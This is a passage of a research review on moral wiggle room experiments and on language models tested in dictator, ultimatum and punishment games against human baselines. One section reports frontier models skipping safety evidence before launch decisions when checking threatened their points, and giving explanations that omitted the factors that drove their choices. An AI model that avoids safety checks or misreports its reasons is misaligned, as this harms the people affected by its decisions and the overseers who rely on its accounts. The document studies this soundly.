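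Ahumada and colleagues replaced the American Red Cross with a local children's hospital and read out an appeal for donations. Participants may have been less inclined to look for excuses when the money would help sick children nearby. The team also replaced 600 choices with 17 lists on which participants marked where their preference switched. This simpler procedure would have reduced any part of the original effect that came from fatigue or confusion.

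Confusion could produce part of the pattern. Comparing a risky donation with one's own money is harder than comparing it with another donation, and people who find a comparison hard may choose a point nearer the middle of the list. Such choices undervalue good chances and overvalue poor ones. In both studies, participants valued risky donations less mainly when the chance of success was high, and Exley found that the value participants placed on their own risky money shifted more when the chance was low. Excuse-seeking can also explain these results, but an average shift in valuations can't show how much each cause contributed.

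### Convenient beliefs about a partner

It is easier to take money from someone who seems to deserve it. Di Tella, Perez-Truglia, Babino and Sigman tested in 2015 whether people think worse of a partner when they can gain more by doing so. An allocator and a partner each start with 10 tokens. The partner chooses between two options:

- keep the tokens at a high value, which was $1.50 each in the replication by Ahumada and colleagues
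- take a private payment of $5 and lower the value of everybody's tokens to $0.50.

The allocator can move tokens between the two accounts without knowing what the partner has chosen. Some allocators can move up to eight tokens and others only two. The partner doesn't know which limit applies, so the limit can't affect how many partners take the payment. If allocators with the higher limit are more likely to think their partner took the payment, the difference must come from their own situation.

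In the original, they were 32.5 percentage points more likely to think so. Ahumada and colleagues found a difference of 22.5 points (p = 0.056). Allocators with the higher limit took 5.2 additional tokens in the original and 2.7 in the replication.

When allocators estimated what share of all partners had taken the payment, the difference was 15.1 points in the original study but only 3.0 in the replication, which was not significant. This is odd because each partner was a random member of the group, so beliefs about the partner and the group should move together. Ahumada and colleagues suggest that allocators distort their beliefs no more than they need to, and need an excuse only for taking from their own partner. The form of the question may also matter. If many allocators think the chance that their partner took the payment is close to 50%, a shift of a few points can change many answers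 from "no" to "yes" while hardly changing the average estimate.

The wording of the instructions is another possible reason. Ahumada and colleagues stated explicitly that partners did not know the allocator's limit, which the original instructions had only implied. Ging-Jehli, Schneider and Weber kept the original instructions and found results similar to the original for both beliefs.

Another conceptual replication, run in Cologne in 2018 with 118 participants, found the opposite. Only 57% of allocators with the high limit thought their partner had taken the payment, compared with 86% of those with the low limit. This experiment used a simpler version of the game, in which taking the payment was nearly always in the partner's financial interest, and 80% of partners took it. Allocators may find it harder to adjust a belief when the answer seems obvious, but that would explain the absence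 of an effect better than a reversed one.

| Experiment | Difference in beliefs about own partner (points) | Difference in beliefs about all partners |
|---|---|---|
| Di Tella and colleagues | +32.5 | +15.1 points |
| Ahumada and colleagues | +22.5 | +3.0 points |
| Ging-Jehli and colleagues | similar to the original | similar to the original |
| Cologne | −29 | negative, averages not significantly different |

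The gap between the results from Pittsburgh and Cologne is too large to be due to chance alone. The effect seems to depend on details that nobody has yet identified.

Ging-Jehli and colleagues also cast doubt on how the original contrast had been interpreted. They asked people outside the game what they thought the partners had done. The estimates of these neutral observers agreed with those of the allocators who could take eight tokens, and were closer to the truth than those of the allocators who could take only two. The allocators with the most to gain therefore seem to have been realistic, while the others thought too well of their partners. If so, the difference between the groups is real but isn't evidence that greed makes people think badly of others.

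Older evidence suggests that people can also adjust their idea of what is fair. In an experiment by Konow (2000), pairs did the same amount of work, but the experimenter arbitrarily credited one person with more money per task. Dictators, who always had the higher credit, kept 59% of the joint earnings. They then divided money between two strangers in the same positions, and 39% of those Konow analysed favoured the stranger with the higher credit, although they had nothing to gain. People who had not first divided earnings between themselves and a partner split the money equally between the strangers.

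Spiekermann treats this as evidence of a self-serving belief about the rule, but notes that dictators may just have identified with the stranger in the same position as them. He also describes an ultimatum game by Bicchieri and Chavez in which a proposer could toss a coin to decide between an equal split and $8 for herself. Among proposers, 81% thought tossing the coin was fair, compared with only 51% of responders.

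### Whether one excuse predicts another

If excuse-seeking were a general trait, people who use one excuse would tend to use others. Ahumada and colleagues had everyone finish with the hidden-information game, to compare each person's behaviour across two tasks. They classified people in each task as excuse-seeking, generous or selfish. The table shows how strongly being each type in the hidden-information game correlated with being that type in the other task.

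| Data | People | Excuse-seeking | Generous | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exley's original | 99 | −0.02 | 0.29 | 0.48 |
| Replication of Exley | 66 | 0.08 | −0.09 | 0.53 |
| Replication of Di Tella and colleagues | 35 | −0.31 | −0.10 | −0.07 |

Participants who were selfish in the risk task also tended to be selfish in the hidden-information game, but those who sought excuses in one did not tend to seek them in the other in any of the three samples. Exley had reported a link between the two excuses, but Ahumada and colleagues found none when they sorted her participants in this simpler way.

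The simplest reading is that these are separate tendencies. Someone who avoids information may not be inclined to exaggerate risks or think badly of a partner. The label "moral wiggle room" would then cover several kinds of behaviour that have little in common except that they lead to selfish choices.

Ahumada and colleagues also suggest that people may use only a limited number of excuses in a short time in front of the same experimenter. People who have already excused one selfish choice may feel they have to behave better in the next task, while people who have been generous may feel entitled to be a little selfish. Either reaction would produce a negative correlation. The correlation of −0.31 in the smallest sample fits this explanation, but its p-value was 0.07, and the correlations in the other two samples were close to zero. An experiment that separated the tasks by several weeks and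 used different experimenters could test the idea.

Imprecise measurement is another possible explanation. Researchers identify excuse-seekers by comparing their choices with and without an excuse, so one careless answer can put someone in the wrong group. If repeating each task gave results that correlated at only 0.3 with the first results, a true correlation of 0.5 between two tendencies would appear as 0.15. The confidence intervals for both of Exley's tasks include that value. The data therefore rule out a strong connection if the types were measured precisely, but they don't rule out a moderate connection hidden by noise.

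Better measures could help settle this. *Wigglers and the Willing* proposes a test in which people make a graded series of choices with and without plausible deniability, so that researchers can estimate how much deniability changes each person's behaviour rather than only assigning them to a type.

### Excuses for not returning a favour

In a dictator game, the recipient has done nothing to earn a gift. Excuses might work less well when the other person has been kind or has taken a risk. *Resisting Moral Wiggle Room* (van der Weele, Kulisa and colleagues, 2014) tested this with two games. In a trust game, the first player can hand over money, which usually grows in value, and trust the second player to return some. In a moonlighting game, the first player can also take money, and the second player can reward or punish the first.

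Van der Weele and colleagues gave the second player in two games an excuse for not reciprocating, similar to excuses that had strongly reduced giving in dictator games. The excuse had no effect on how often people reciprocated in either game. The researchers concluded that concern for one's image is not a key reason people reciprocate, and doubted that the earlier findings apply beyond the dictator game.

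Two other experiments point the other way. *Reciprocity under moral wiggle room* (Regner, 2025) stayed close to the 2007 dictator design, adding only an earlier stage in which the first player could take a safe payment or enter the game. Second players chose selfishly significantly more often when they had moral wiggle room. *Do I Care if You Know I Betrayed You?* (Li and Cox) compared situations with identical payments that differed in whether the first player could see that the other player had betrayed her trust. More people betrayed it when they could obscure what they had done.

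Excuses can therefore make people reciprocate less, although the effect may be smaller than on generosity towards a stranger who has done nothing for them. An excuse changes the behaviour only of people who would otherwise have been kind reluctantly, and being trusted may make some of them kind willingly. The experiments also offered different excuses in different games, which could explain the conflicting results even if trust made no difference. To measure the effect of trust, researchers would have to give the same excuse to people from the same group in both a dictator game and a trust game with equal payoffs.

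## Human results as yardsticks for language models since 2022

Since 2022, researchers have given language models the dictator game, the ultimatum game and third-party punishment many times, and have begun to test them on hidden information. To judge whether a model behaves fairly, they compare it with a meta-analytic average, one classic experiment, or new human participants given the same task. The choice of comparison can determine the result. By one published test, only one of twelve models makes ultimatum offers like people's, but eight do by another reasonable test of the same offers.

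### Early studies, 2022 to 2024

The first studies mostly tested whether models could stand in for human participants. Horton gave GPT-3 choices from simple dictator games that Charness and Rabin had run with people in 2002. Aher and colleagues had models answer in the role of many different people. They reproduced several classic experiments this way, as Chan, Riché and Clifton note in *Towards the Scalable Evaluation of Cooperativeness in Language Models* (2023). Mei and colleagues (2024) compared ChatGPT's choices with those of a much broader group, tens of thousands of people from more than 50 countries. Where ChatGPT differed from the average person, it was usually more generous or cooperative.

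*General Social Agents* (2025) uses people's answers in six of Charness and Rabin's games as a training set for AI agents, which differ in how much weight they give to efficiency, self-interest and inequality. It compares them with agents given irrelevant traits, such as a liking for taxidermy. The human data show how often people chose each option in one set of experiments, so agents tuned to match them may not match people elsewhere.

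Other early studies did not need a human average. Phelps and Russell (2023), in *The Machine Psychology of Cooperation*, tested whether GPT-3.5 could act on descriptions of altruism, cooperation, competitiveness and selfishness in games including a one-shot dictator game. Chan and colleagues gave GPT-3 models written scenarios, such as a rich man deciding how much to share with an old friend, and offered a generous, an equal and a stingy option. In their "ultimatum game", a refusal cost only the person who refused. This is the impunity game that Bolton and Zwick studied in 1995, so the usual human ultimatum-game rejection rates would be the wrong baseline.

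By 2024, it was clear that one model's results could not represent all models. *Can Machines Think Like Humans* (Ma, 2024) compared giving in the dictator game within and across model families, and with giving by people. Assigning a model a human identity did not make it give as people do, and the results varied with the model and the prompt in no clear pattern.

### Dictator gifts of about half

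Many later studies compare models with the 28% in Engel's meta-analysis. In *Benevolent Dictators?* (2025), Einwiller, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues examined how much giving depends on the system prompt, the standing instructions a developer places before the user's message. They asked eight models, including GPT-4.1 mini, Claude 3 Haiku and Gemini 2.0 Flash, to divide $10 with another participant. They wrote ten neutral versions of the request and ran each ten times, for up to 100 answers per model and setting.

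Most of the models typically split the money equally, whichever of eight system prompts they had. Short prompts such as "You are a helpful assistant" changed little. The longer prompts that companies write for their own chatbots sometimes changed a lot:

- With DeepSeek's prompt, the DeepSeek, Gemini, GPT and Llama models became markedly more generous.
- With Grok's prompt, the Gemini, GPT and Llama models did.
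- Claude's prompt had no significant effect on any model.

Einwiller and colleagues also name Llama among the models that hardly reacted to the system prompt, so Llama's result is unclear. Gemini gave far more when the sum was in "BTC" than when it was in "Bitcoin". It also gave a larger share when the sum was larger, whereas people give a slightly smaller share.

Engel's average suits this test fairly well because it mainly describes people dividing money they did not earn between themselves and an anonymous person. Average giving in standard human studies ranges from 6% to 47%, so a model that always gives half is more generous than any of those groups was on average. However, about one in six people in the dictator role also gives exactly half.

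It is much less certain that these models are more altruistic than people. The human average reflects a compromise between being fair and keeping the money, but a model has no use for $10. Einwiller and colleagues include a lack of self-interest and a reliance on fairness as the safe answer among the possible explanations. If either is right, the model gives up nothing by sharing, so its gift doesn't measure how much it would sacrifice.

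Matching the human average would not prove much either, because a model's average can change with the prompt. In *Understanding the Mechanism of Altruism in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) had Llama-3.1-8B divide 100 units of money. It gave 46.4% on average with a neutral prompt, 49.1% when told it was a generous person, and 22.1% when "generous" was changed to "selfish". The selfish prompt brought the model closer to the human average of 28% than the neutral prompt did.

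Zhang and colleagues then looked for patterns of internal activity that separate the generous answers from the selfish ones. They found 2,048 candidates, 0.024% of the patterns their tool can distinguish. Replacing the activity of one group of these under the generous prompt with its values from the selfish condition reduced giving by 10.3 points, compared with 0.6 points for a random group of the same size. They also combined the differences into a single adjustment that can smoothly raise giving towards an equal split or lower it towards nothing. A researcher could presumably use such an adjustment to set the model's average gift to 28% without making the model's reasons, or the spread of its gifts, any more human.

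### One match in twelve, or eight

*Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions* (Bin Tareaf, 2026) makes the most systematic use of meta-analytic averages so far. It tests twelve open-weight models small enough to run on one graphics card. Its human reference values are a mean ultimatum offer of 40%, a rejection rate of 16% and a mean dictator gift of 28%. Each model played six runs of 50 one-shot games in the standard version, except R1-Distill, which completed only three runs. Bin Tareaf counted a model's offers or gifts as equivalent to people's if the 90% confidence interval of the difference lay within 5 percentage points of zero, a margin he had published before the first run.

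One model of the twelve, Qwen2.5-14B, matched the ultimatum offer. None matched dictator giving.

The 40% is a sound summary of past ultimatum experiments, but the margin is stricter than the human data justify. Human studies differ so much that, if their average offers follow a normal distribution, about two in five would miss the 40% by more than 5 points. A new one could easily find an average between 29% and 52%, and eight of the twelve models fall in that range:

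| Average offer | Models |
|---|---|
| 20–22% | R1-Distill, Qwen3-8B, Gemma2-9B |
| 40% | Qwen2.5-14B |
| 47–51% | Llama3.1-8B, Qwen3-32B, Phi3-mini, Qwen3-14B, Qwen3-4B, Qwen1.5-7B, Mistral-7B |
| 60% | Qwen2.5-7B |

Comparing models with the wider range shows which ones could pass for some group of people, while Bin Tareaf tested which ones match the average group. Neither test reveals much about individual offers. Qwen2.5-14B averaged 40% in every run with almost no variation, which suggests that it made nearly the same offer each time, unlike any group of human proposers.

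Bin Tareaf also changed details that don't affect the rules. In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, where two players choose between cooperating and exploiting each other, listing the two actions in the opposite order lowered one model's cooperation by 58 points. Such changes caused a significant shift in only 8 of 71 comparisons, while changes that gave the model new content, such as a selfish persona or an instruction to reason step by step, did so in 56 of 111. A model's agreement with a human average may therefore hold for only one version of the prompt.

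### Refusals that ignore the incentive

The 16% rejection rate is a weaker reference value than the 40% offer because it depends on which offers responders receive. Bin Tareaf dealt with this by giving every model the same nine offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100, twenty times each. The pooled human curve by Akdeniz and van Veelen implies a rejection rate of about 24% on those offers, so a model that matched that curve exactly would still differ from the 16% reference value.

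He then changed the payoffs so that a responder who refused an offer received 40 points. Someone who cares about money should now refuse any offer below 40, whereas a model that only repeats its training text about the game would keep its usual threshold for refusing.

Only R1-Distill set its minimum acceptable offer where the new payoffs require. It refused offers of 10 to 37 in more than 95% of games and accepted offers of 40 and above. It was also the only model trained to reason at length, so it is unclear whether that training caused the result. Qwen3-8B accepted every offer under both sets of payoffs, taking 10 points when it could have had 40. Qwen2.5-14B, whose offers had matched the human mean, lowered its minimum from 33 to 10 even though the new payoffs rewarded refusing low offers.

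Qwen3-32B had no clear cutoff between refusing and accepting offers in the ordinary game, but had one at 30 points in the changed game. Bin Tareaf calls this a memorised human boundary because he puts the human cutoff at roughly a third of the money. The pooled human data don't support that figure for responders who face an actual offer, since they are equally likely to refuse or accept about 14%. The model's cutoff is still wrong for the payoffs, but its origin is uncertain.

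When researchers ask a model for the lowest offer it would accept, instead of making it an offer, its answer should be compared with human results from the strategy method, in which people state their minimum in advance. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) reports that the models offered $25 to $57, mostly between $30 and $50, and typically set their minimum near $20. Meta AI's model would have accepted $1. If the sum was $100, as these figures suggest, most of the models' minimums are a little lower than people's, which are more often between 25% and 50% of the sum than below 25%. The study compares the models with widely documented norms of fairness in general, and that comparison is too vague to show this difference.

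Refusals in the ultimatum game are also easy to misread. Fan, Murugan and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting and Steering LLM Agents for Social Simulations*, used the game to measure altruism in Llama-3.3-70B. They ran 40 agents as responders and compared them with existing human experiments. By changing the mix of worked examples in the prompt, they moved the agents' acceptance threshold from roughly 10 to 40 tokens out of 100. To train one of their tools, they labelled accepted offers "high altruism" and refused ones "low altruism". But a purely selfish responder also accepts every positive offer, so acceptance alone can't separate an altruistic agent from a selfish one, and a dictator game would have been a better test.

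### New participants for the same task

No meta-analysis gives a rate for third-party punishment, so a new human sample is the best available baseline. *Outraged AI* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,017 people with 4,068 AI agents, 1,017 each from GPT-3.5, o3-mini, DeepSeek-V3 and DeepSeek-R1. An allocator divided 30 points with a recipient. The observer had 10 points and could give up between 0 and 9 of them, depending on the round, to reduce the allocator's earnings to zero.

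All four models punished more than people did. The odds of punishment were 11.7 times as high for o3-mini as for people, 34.8 times for GPT-3.5 and 44.9 times for DeepSeek-R1. If people punished in half of all cases, o3-mini would punish in about 92%. DeepSeek-V3's published odds ratio doesn't match the coefficient beside it. People also punished less when it cost more. The models mostly reacted less to the cost, and GPT-3.5 punished more as the cost rose.

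Liu and colleagues also report that people punished more often as the division became more unfair, while the models' punishment rate jumped between an equal split and 16 to 14 and then stayed high. The models' pattern looks less unusual beside the original Zurich experiment, where the degree of unfairness affected how much observers spent on punishment but had little effect on how many of them punished. Liu and colleagues' participants could not choose a mild punishment, so those who thought 16 to 14 only slightly unfair had to take everything from the allocator or do nothing. The difference between people and models is real in this task, but it might change if participants could choose how much to punish.

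The procedure also affected how often people punished. In the main study, people and models rated their feelings after seeing the division. In a second study, which included 142 new human participants, only some did. Reporting emotions roughly doubled the odds that people would punish, and the effect was larger for three of the four models. The comparison in the main study is still fair because both people and models reported their feelings, but its human rate is probably too high to use as a yardstick for a test that doesn't ask about feelings.

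*Large Language Models Exhibit Human-Like Bayesian Hypocrisy* (2026) shows that a model can match people's typical response in one condition without reproducing the difference between conditions. It repeats part of a 2019 study by Cao and colleagues with new human participants, GPT-4o and a Claude model. Each participant or model could transfer up to 30 cents to a person who had made either a "Bayesian" judgement, based on what was statistically likely, or an "egalitarian" one. People's median transfer was 15 cents to the egalitarian and nothing to the Bayesian. GPT-4o consistently transferred 15 cents to both, so it matched the human median only for the egalitarian. Both models transferred only 0 or 15 cents, while people used the whole range.

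Comparing only the direction of an effect in models and people avoids having to choose the right human average. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests whether models give more in the dictator game when sad than when neutral, with sums from $5 to $15. Models that reason before answering shifted in the direction that the study takes from human research, while the others were inconsistent. This is a modest standard, because a shift of any size in that direction passes.

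### Answers the models may have read

Language models learn from text that includes descriptions of these experiments, so a human-like answer may be recalled from that text. *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal* (2026) ran 41,904 trials on seven classic psychological experiments. Some effects appeared only when the prompt named the experiment. A single sentence about the agent's persona could also remove, weaken or reverse an effect.

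Changing an experiment's payoffs is more informative than asking a model whether it knows the experiment. In Bin Tareaf's benchmark, the models' ability to name a game from its instructions did not predict how they behaved in it. When the payoffs change, as they did with his 40 points for refusing, a model that copies the original results will answer differently from one that responds to the new payoffs, whether or not it can name its source.

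Researchers also adapt the human games, sometimes considerably. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) took its dictator, ultimatum and punishment games from one study of people but changed the settings to suit prompts and automatic scoring. Such changes make it harder for a model to copy an answer, but they weaken the case for applying the published human results to the new version.

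### Hidden information

There is still very little evidence on whether models use ignorance as an excuse. In *Moral Decision-Making Without Self-Image*, Hua (2026) has registered a study in which a language model plays the hidden-information game under prompts that tell it to reason by different criteria. Hua aims to test whether people's behaviour in this game depends on protecting their self-image, which he assumes the model does not do. The study is due to run until 31 December 2026.

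In one part of the study, people will judge how appropriate the possible choices are, with and without full information. This will show what people think of ignorance, but not how often they choose it. To measure that, an amended plan adds human players, with 80 runs under hidden information and 40 under full information for each of three versions of the payoffs. Hua will then not have to rely on earlier studies, whose rates of ignorance vary widely.

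The closest published test is Tafveez (2026), *Do Frontier Models Seek Safety Evidence Before Acting?*. GPT-5.5, o3, Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to decide whether to launch a system, in settings such as healthcare and fraud detection. They could first inspect safety evidence or skip it. A successful launch earned 100 points, a failure after launch cost 150, and cancelling earned nothing. One part of the study used 50 scenarios to separate the price of looking from the duties that come with knowing:

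| Share of cases in which the model looked | GPT-5.5 | o3 | Opus 4.8 | Sonnet 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free, no duty to act on a problem | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Costs 60 points, no duty | 33% | 18% | 72% | 32% |
| Free, with a duty and possible delay or cancellation | 100% | 40% | 100% | 90% |

When Tafveez kept the duty but removed the threat of cancellation, o3 looked in 86% of cases and Sonnet 4.6 in 96%. Most of the avoidance therefore seems to come from the threat to the points rather than the burden of knowing. None of the models' explanations for skipping fit the category of strategic ignorance, but this is weaker evidence because other tests in the study found that the models often named factors that had little effect on their choices and omitted some that mattered.

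About 40% of people avoid free information in the human studies, while all four models looked every time when looking deducted no points and created no duty. The two figures aren't comparable, because a dictator who opens the hidden payments learns only about somebody else's money, while the evidence in Tafveez's scenarios also helps the model protect its own score. Suppose there is a problem with probability p and an undetected problem always causes a failure. Launching without looking is then worth 100 − 250p points on average. Looking first and cancelling if there is a problem is worth 100 − 100p, minus any points deducted for looking. Looking therefore adds 150p points before the deduction, so even a purely selfish agent should look when nothing is deducted. If looking deducts 60 points, it raises the average score only when p is above 40%.

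By that calculation, some of the skipping in the second row was sensible, but the models' choices did not match it closely. When Tafveez raised the probability to 70% in cases where a model had skipped, only 9% of o3's decisions and 19% of GPT-5.5's changed, compared with 66% of Opus 4.8's. He took only predictions from the human research and tested no people, which suits his question about safety. A test of moral wiggle room would need information that concerns only someone else, and a second condition in which the model is given that information from the start.

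These four models are also newer or more capable than most of the models tested in the dictator and ultimatum studies. Results from Claude 3 Haiku or a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model are a poor guide to how the leading systems of late 2026 would divide money.

### What people find appropriate from a machine

These studies all compare a model with what people do, but Niszczota and Antoniou (2026), in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models acting on their behalf?*, asked what people think a model should do. Their two experiments had 2,658 participants after exclusions, from samples representative of the United Kingdom and the United States.

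In the first, 1,153 British participants rated how socially appropriate it was for a dictator to give away each amount from £0 to £10 out of £10. The ratings ran from −1 (very inappropriate) to 1 (very appropriate). For half of the participants, the dictator was a person, and for the others it was a language model to which a person had delegated the decision. Participants could earn a bonus by choosing the most common rating in their group, which encourages people to report the shared norm instead of their own opinion.

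| Amount given | Rating for a model minus rating for a person |
|---|---|
| £0 | −0.10 |
| £2 | −0.17 |
| £4 | −0.21 |
| £5 | −0.20 |
| £6 | −0.12 |
| £7 | −0.10 |
| £8 | −0.06 (not significant) |
| £10 | +0.07 (not significant) |

Participants rated eight of the eleven splits lower when they came from a model, including seven of the ten unequal ones. The differences are modest. Neighbouring ratings are 0.67 apart, so a gap of 0.20 is equivalent to three in ten people choosing the next lower rating.

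Participants rated an equal split the most appropriate choice for both human and model dictators, but they rated it lower when the dictator was a model. Its rating fell by almost as much as that of any other split and by twice as much as that of giving nothing, though very selfish splits may have had less room to fall because people rate them low anyway. An equal split is not stingy, so part of the drop is probably disapproval of letting a machine decide at all, not just a wish for machines to be more generous than humans. There is still some sign of that wish, since giving away the whole £10 did not lose approval and nearly twice as many participants gave it their highest rating when the dictator was a model.

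In the second experiment, 1,505 Americans rated how appropriate it was to refuse ultimatum offers. Their ratings did not differ significantly between refusals by a person and refusals by a model acting for a person. They rated refusing an offer as more appropriate overall when the model made it than when a person did, but the difference was significant only for offers of 6 to 10 out of 10. Niszczota and Antoniou had predicted a larger difference for low offers.

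In two 2025 experiments, people were less willing to accept unfair offers from AI than from humans. Blount found the opposite for offers from a computer in 1995. A model that bargains for a person may seem more like that person's tool than like a neutral machine. This could explain the change, but the experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

### Is human behaviour the right standard?

If a model is supposed to simulate people, human behaviour is the right standard by definition. An economist who uses simulated dictator-game players to predict a real experiment needs them to give about 28% on average, with many giving nothing, even if that behaviour is unattractive. The only dispute is about which people the model should match. Bin Tareaf points out that his reference values come overwhelmingly from participants in rich Western countries, often students, so a model could match them perfectly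 yet resemble only a small part of humanity. By the same reasoning, a model that doesn't match them may still resemble people elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues defend a human standard for agents that act in the world, which is the harder case. People in their study weighed fairness against cost, while the models enforced fairness almost regardless of cost. Liu and colleagues compare the models' behavior to an early stage of human development and want future models to weigh the two more as adults do. An agent that spends nine tenths of its money to punish a 16 to 14 split does seem badly calibrated because it wastes money, but that objection would be just as strong if most people did the same.

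Chan and colleagues measure what a model does in a situation with known incentives and mostly leave it to society to decide what the model ought to do. The hidden-information game gives a good reason to separate these questions, because many people in it avoid finding out whom they hurt, and hardly anyone would want an agent to learn that habit in order to be more human.

One reply is that human judgements can serve as the standard where human behaviour can't. British participants considered an equal split the most appropriate choice for both people and models, but people in the dictator game give 28% on average. A model that gives 46% is therefore slightly too selfish by the standard of those judgements, though much too generous compared with how people behave.

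Human judgements don't settle the matter either, because the ratings concern a £10 windfall. When a model divides a user's money, the user may want it to give what she would have given, while the recipient may hope for half. The human averages describe people who were free to give away their own money, but an agent needs the user's permission to be generous with hers.

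## How to compare an AI agent with a human baseline

Even where human behaviour is the right standard for an AI agent, any of three differences can easily make a language model look more or less human than it is. The human results come from many separate people, while the model's answers all come from one system. Most of the people played for money, and the model earns nothing. The model may also have learned about the experiment from its training text.

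### Study averages and individual choices

A tester should compare a model's average with both the mean and the range of human study averages, but neither comparison covers individual choices. In Engel's dictator data, about 36 of every 100 people give nothing, 17 give half and 5 give everything. If each of the other 42 gives 35%, the average is 28%. The table compares this simplified group with three invented models. The distance, known as the Wasserstein distance, is how many percentage points the gifts would have to move, on average, to turn one set into the other.

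| Invented model | Average gift | Distance from the human group (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Always gives 28% | 28% | 20 |
| Always gives half | 50% | 27 |
| Gives half in 56 of 100 answers, nothing in 44 | 28% | 10 |

A model that always gives 28% matches the human average exactly but is not much closer to the human group than a model that always gives half. A model that switches between giving nothing and giving half, with the same 28% average, is twice as close to the human group.

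Bin Tareaf used this distance for a game whose full human distribution was available. In this game, each player requests 11 to 20 points and receives them, plus 20 more for requesting exactly one point less than the other player. The models' distance from people, as a share of the range of possible requests, ran from 0.06 for Qwen3-32B to 0.64 for Qwen3-4B. For the dictator and ultimatum games, he used only human averages, which he acknowledges is a weaker test. Comparing distributions requires individual choices, like those Bilén and colleagues collected.

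Even a close match between distributions can mislead. In the human group, 36 different people give nothing, whereas the invented model that switches is a single agent that gives nothing in 44 of its 100 answers. That model may be good enough for simulating a crowd, but someone who lets it divide her money gets an agent that behaves unpredictably rather than like a typical person.

### One model is not a hundred people

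A hundred answers from one model contain much less information than independent answers from a hundred people, especially if many of the model's answers are to the same prompt. In the dictator games run by Einwiller and colleagues, the DeepSeek and Claude models stayed close to an equal split, but the amount Gemini gave varied sharply with subtle changes in wording. For a model like Gemini, ten answers to one wording reveal little about how it would answer another.

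Suppose a model's average gift varies between wordings with a standard deviation of 8 points, and its answers to any one wording vary with a standard deviation of 4 points. With ten wordings and ten answers to each, the standard error of the overall average is

√(8²/10 + 4²/100) ≈ 2.6 points.

A tester who treats the answers as if they came from 100 independent people would calculate a standard error of √((8² + 4²)/100) ≈ 0.9 points, making her error bars about a third of the correct length. Collecting 10,000 answers to each wording would reduce the true standard error only to 2.5 points, while using 40 wordings with ten answers each would halve it to 1.3.

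Several of the models Bin Tareaf tested made almost the same average ultimatum offer in every run, so the error bars calculated from those runs have almost no width. Such small error bars show only that the results are repeatable with that prompt. When he presented the same rules differently, the average offer from two of the Qwen3 models changed by nearly half the sum being divided, although he had only two runs for each presentation.

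For a claim about language models in general, each model counts as one observation. Bin Tareaf tested twelve models, and their average ultimatum offers have a mean of 42.5%, close to the human 40%. Even if the twelve were a random sample, which they are not because seven are versions of Qwen, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 34% to 51%. The mean also doesn't show how much the models differ.

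### A margin for equivalence

Finding no significant difference between a model and people does not show that they match, because the test may have had too little data to detect a difference.

In an equivalence test, the tester chooses a margin, the largest difference she would consider unimportant, and starts by assuming that the true difference is at least that large. She declares a match only if two one-sided tests, each at the 5% level, reject this assumption in both directions. In practice, she checks whether the 90% confidence interval of the difference lies entirely within the margin. The table shows three invented results with a margin of 5 points.

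| Difference between model and people | Standard error | 95% interval | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Match? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 points | 6 | −5 to 19 | −3 to 17 | no | no |
| 1.5 points | 0.5 | 0.5 to 2.5 | 0.7 to 2.3 | yes | yes |
| 1 point | 1 | −1 to 3 | −0.6 to 2.6 | no | yes |

A careless tester might call the model human-like based on the top row, although the true difference could easily be 15 points. The difference in the middle row is real but too small to matter.

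The tester has to set the margin (the largest difference that still counts as a match) before she sees the results, as Bin Tareaf did. Otherwise she could choose a margin that gives the result she wants. For example, if the 90% interval for the difference between the model and people runs from 1 to 6 points, the model matches people with a margin of 7 but not with a margin of 5.

The right margin for error depends on what the model is for. In ordinary dictator games, describing the choice as taking instead of giving changes the result by just under 4 points. An economist using simulated players to predict that change can't accept errors of 5 points, which could hide the whole effect.

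Showing that an AI agent matches a human baseline also takes more data than many testers collect. If people's gifts have a standard deviation of 25 points and the margin is 5 points, a tester needs about 215 people for an 80% chance of confirming a match when the true averages are identical. This assumes that she knows the model's average almost exactly. If it is as uncertain as the human average, she needs about 430 people.

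### The same change and the same text

Testers can avoid some of these difficulties by comparing how much behaviour changes between versions of a game, instead of comparing behaviour in a single version. A model may favour equal splits in every version, which makes its choices in any one version hard to interpret, but the tester can still compare how far its choices and people's choices move when the game changes. The change must be the same for both, so a study with the same payoffs, recipient and default as the test is a better reference than the 16-point average effect of hidden information, which combines many versions of the game.

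A model that gives half regardless of the prompt will show no effect of anonymity, framing or hidden information, but this doesn't mean it has resisted them. Before interpreting a contrast of zero, the tester should check that the model's answers change with something that ought to matter, such as the price of giving.

A model's answers may also depend on how the game is described. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a way to measure this in seven tasks, including the dictator and ultimatum games. Researchers use a model's answers to some descriptions of a game to fit a rule that predicts its choices from the payoffs. They then apply the rule to a description they left out and compare it with a rule fitted to that description. If the first rule predicts much worse, the original answers depended on the description as well as the payoffs.

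When the model's task differs from the published one in its procedure, sum of money or answer format, the tester needs new human participants. They should read the same text as the model, choose from the same options and answer any extra questions in the same order. Liu and colleagues did this in their study of punishment, where asking people about their emotions made them punish more.

Both groups also need the same rules about whose answers count. Amir, Rand and Gal (2012), in *Economic Games on the Internet*, admitted only people who had correctly answered every question about the rules of the game. If testers check a model's understanding this way, they should give both groups the questions, because working out the payments may affect the choice. Einwiller and colleagues excluded refusals and answers they could not use. If a model tends to refuse when it would otherwise have been selfish,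 dropping its refusals makes it look more generous, so testers should report how many answers they dropped.

### Choices without money

A model receives no money, so its choices are more like those of people who divide imaginary money. Amir and colleagues randomly assigned 756 online workers to play one of four games, either for up to $1 or for worthless points. The table shows their results for the two fairness games.

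| | Points without value | Up to $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Average dictator gift | 43.8% | 33.2% |
| Average ultimatum offer | 46.1% | 49.7% |
| Gap between the games | 2.3 points | 16.5 points |

Real money significantly reduced dictator gifts but had only a small, marginally significant effect on ultimatum offers, so the gap between the games was much wider with real money than without it. Each condition had about 95 people, so both gaps are uncertain by several points, but chance is unlikely to explain the whole difference between them.

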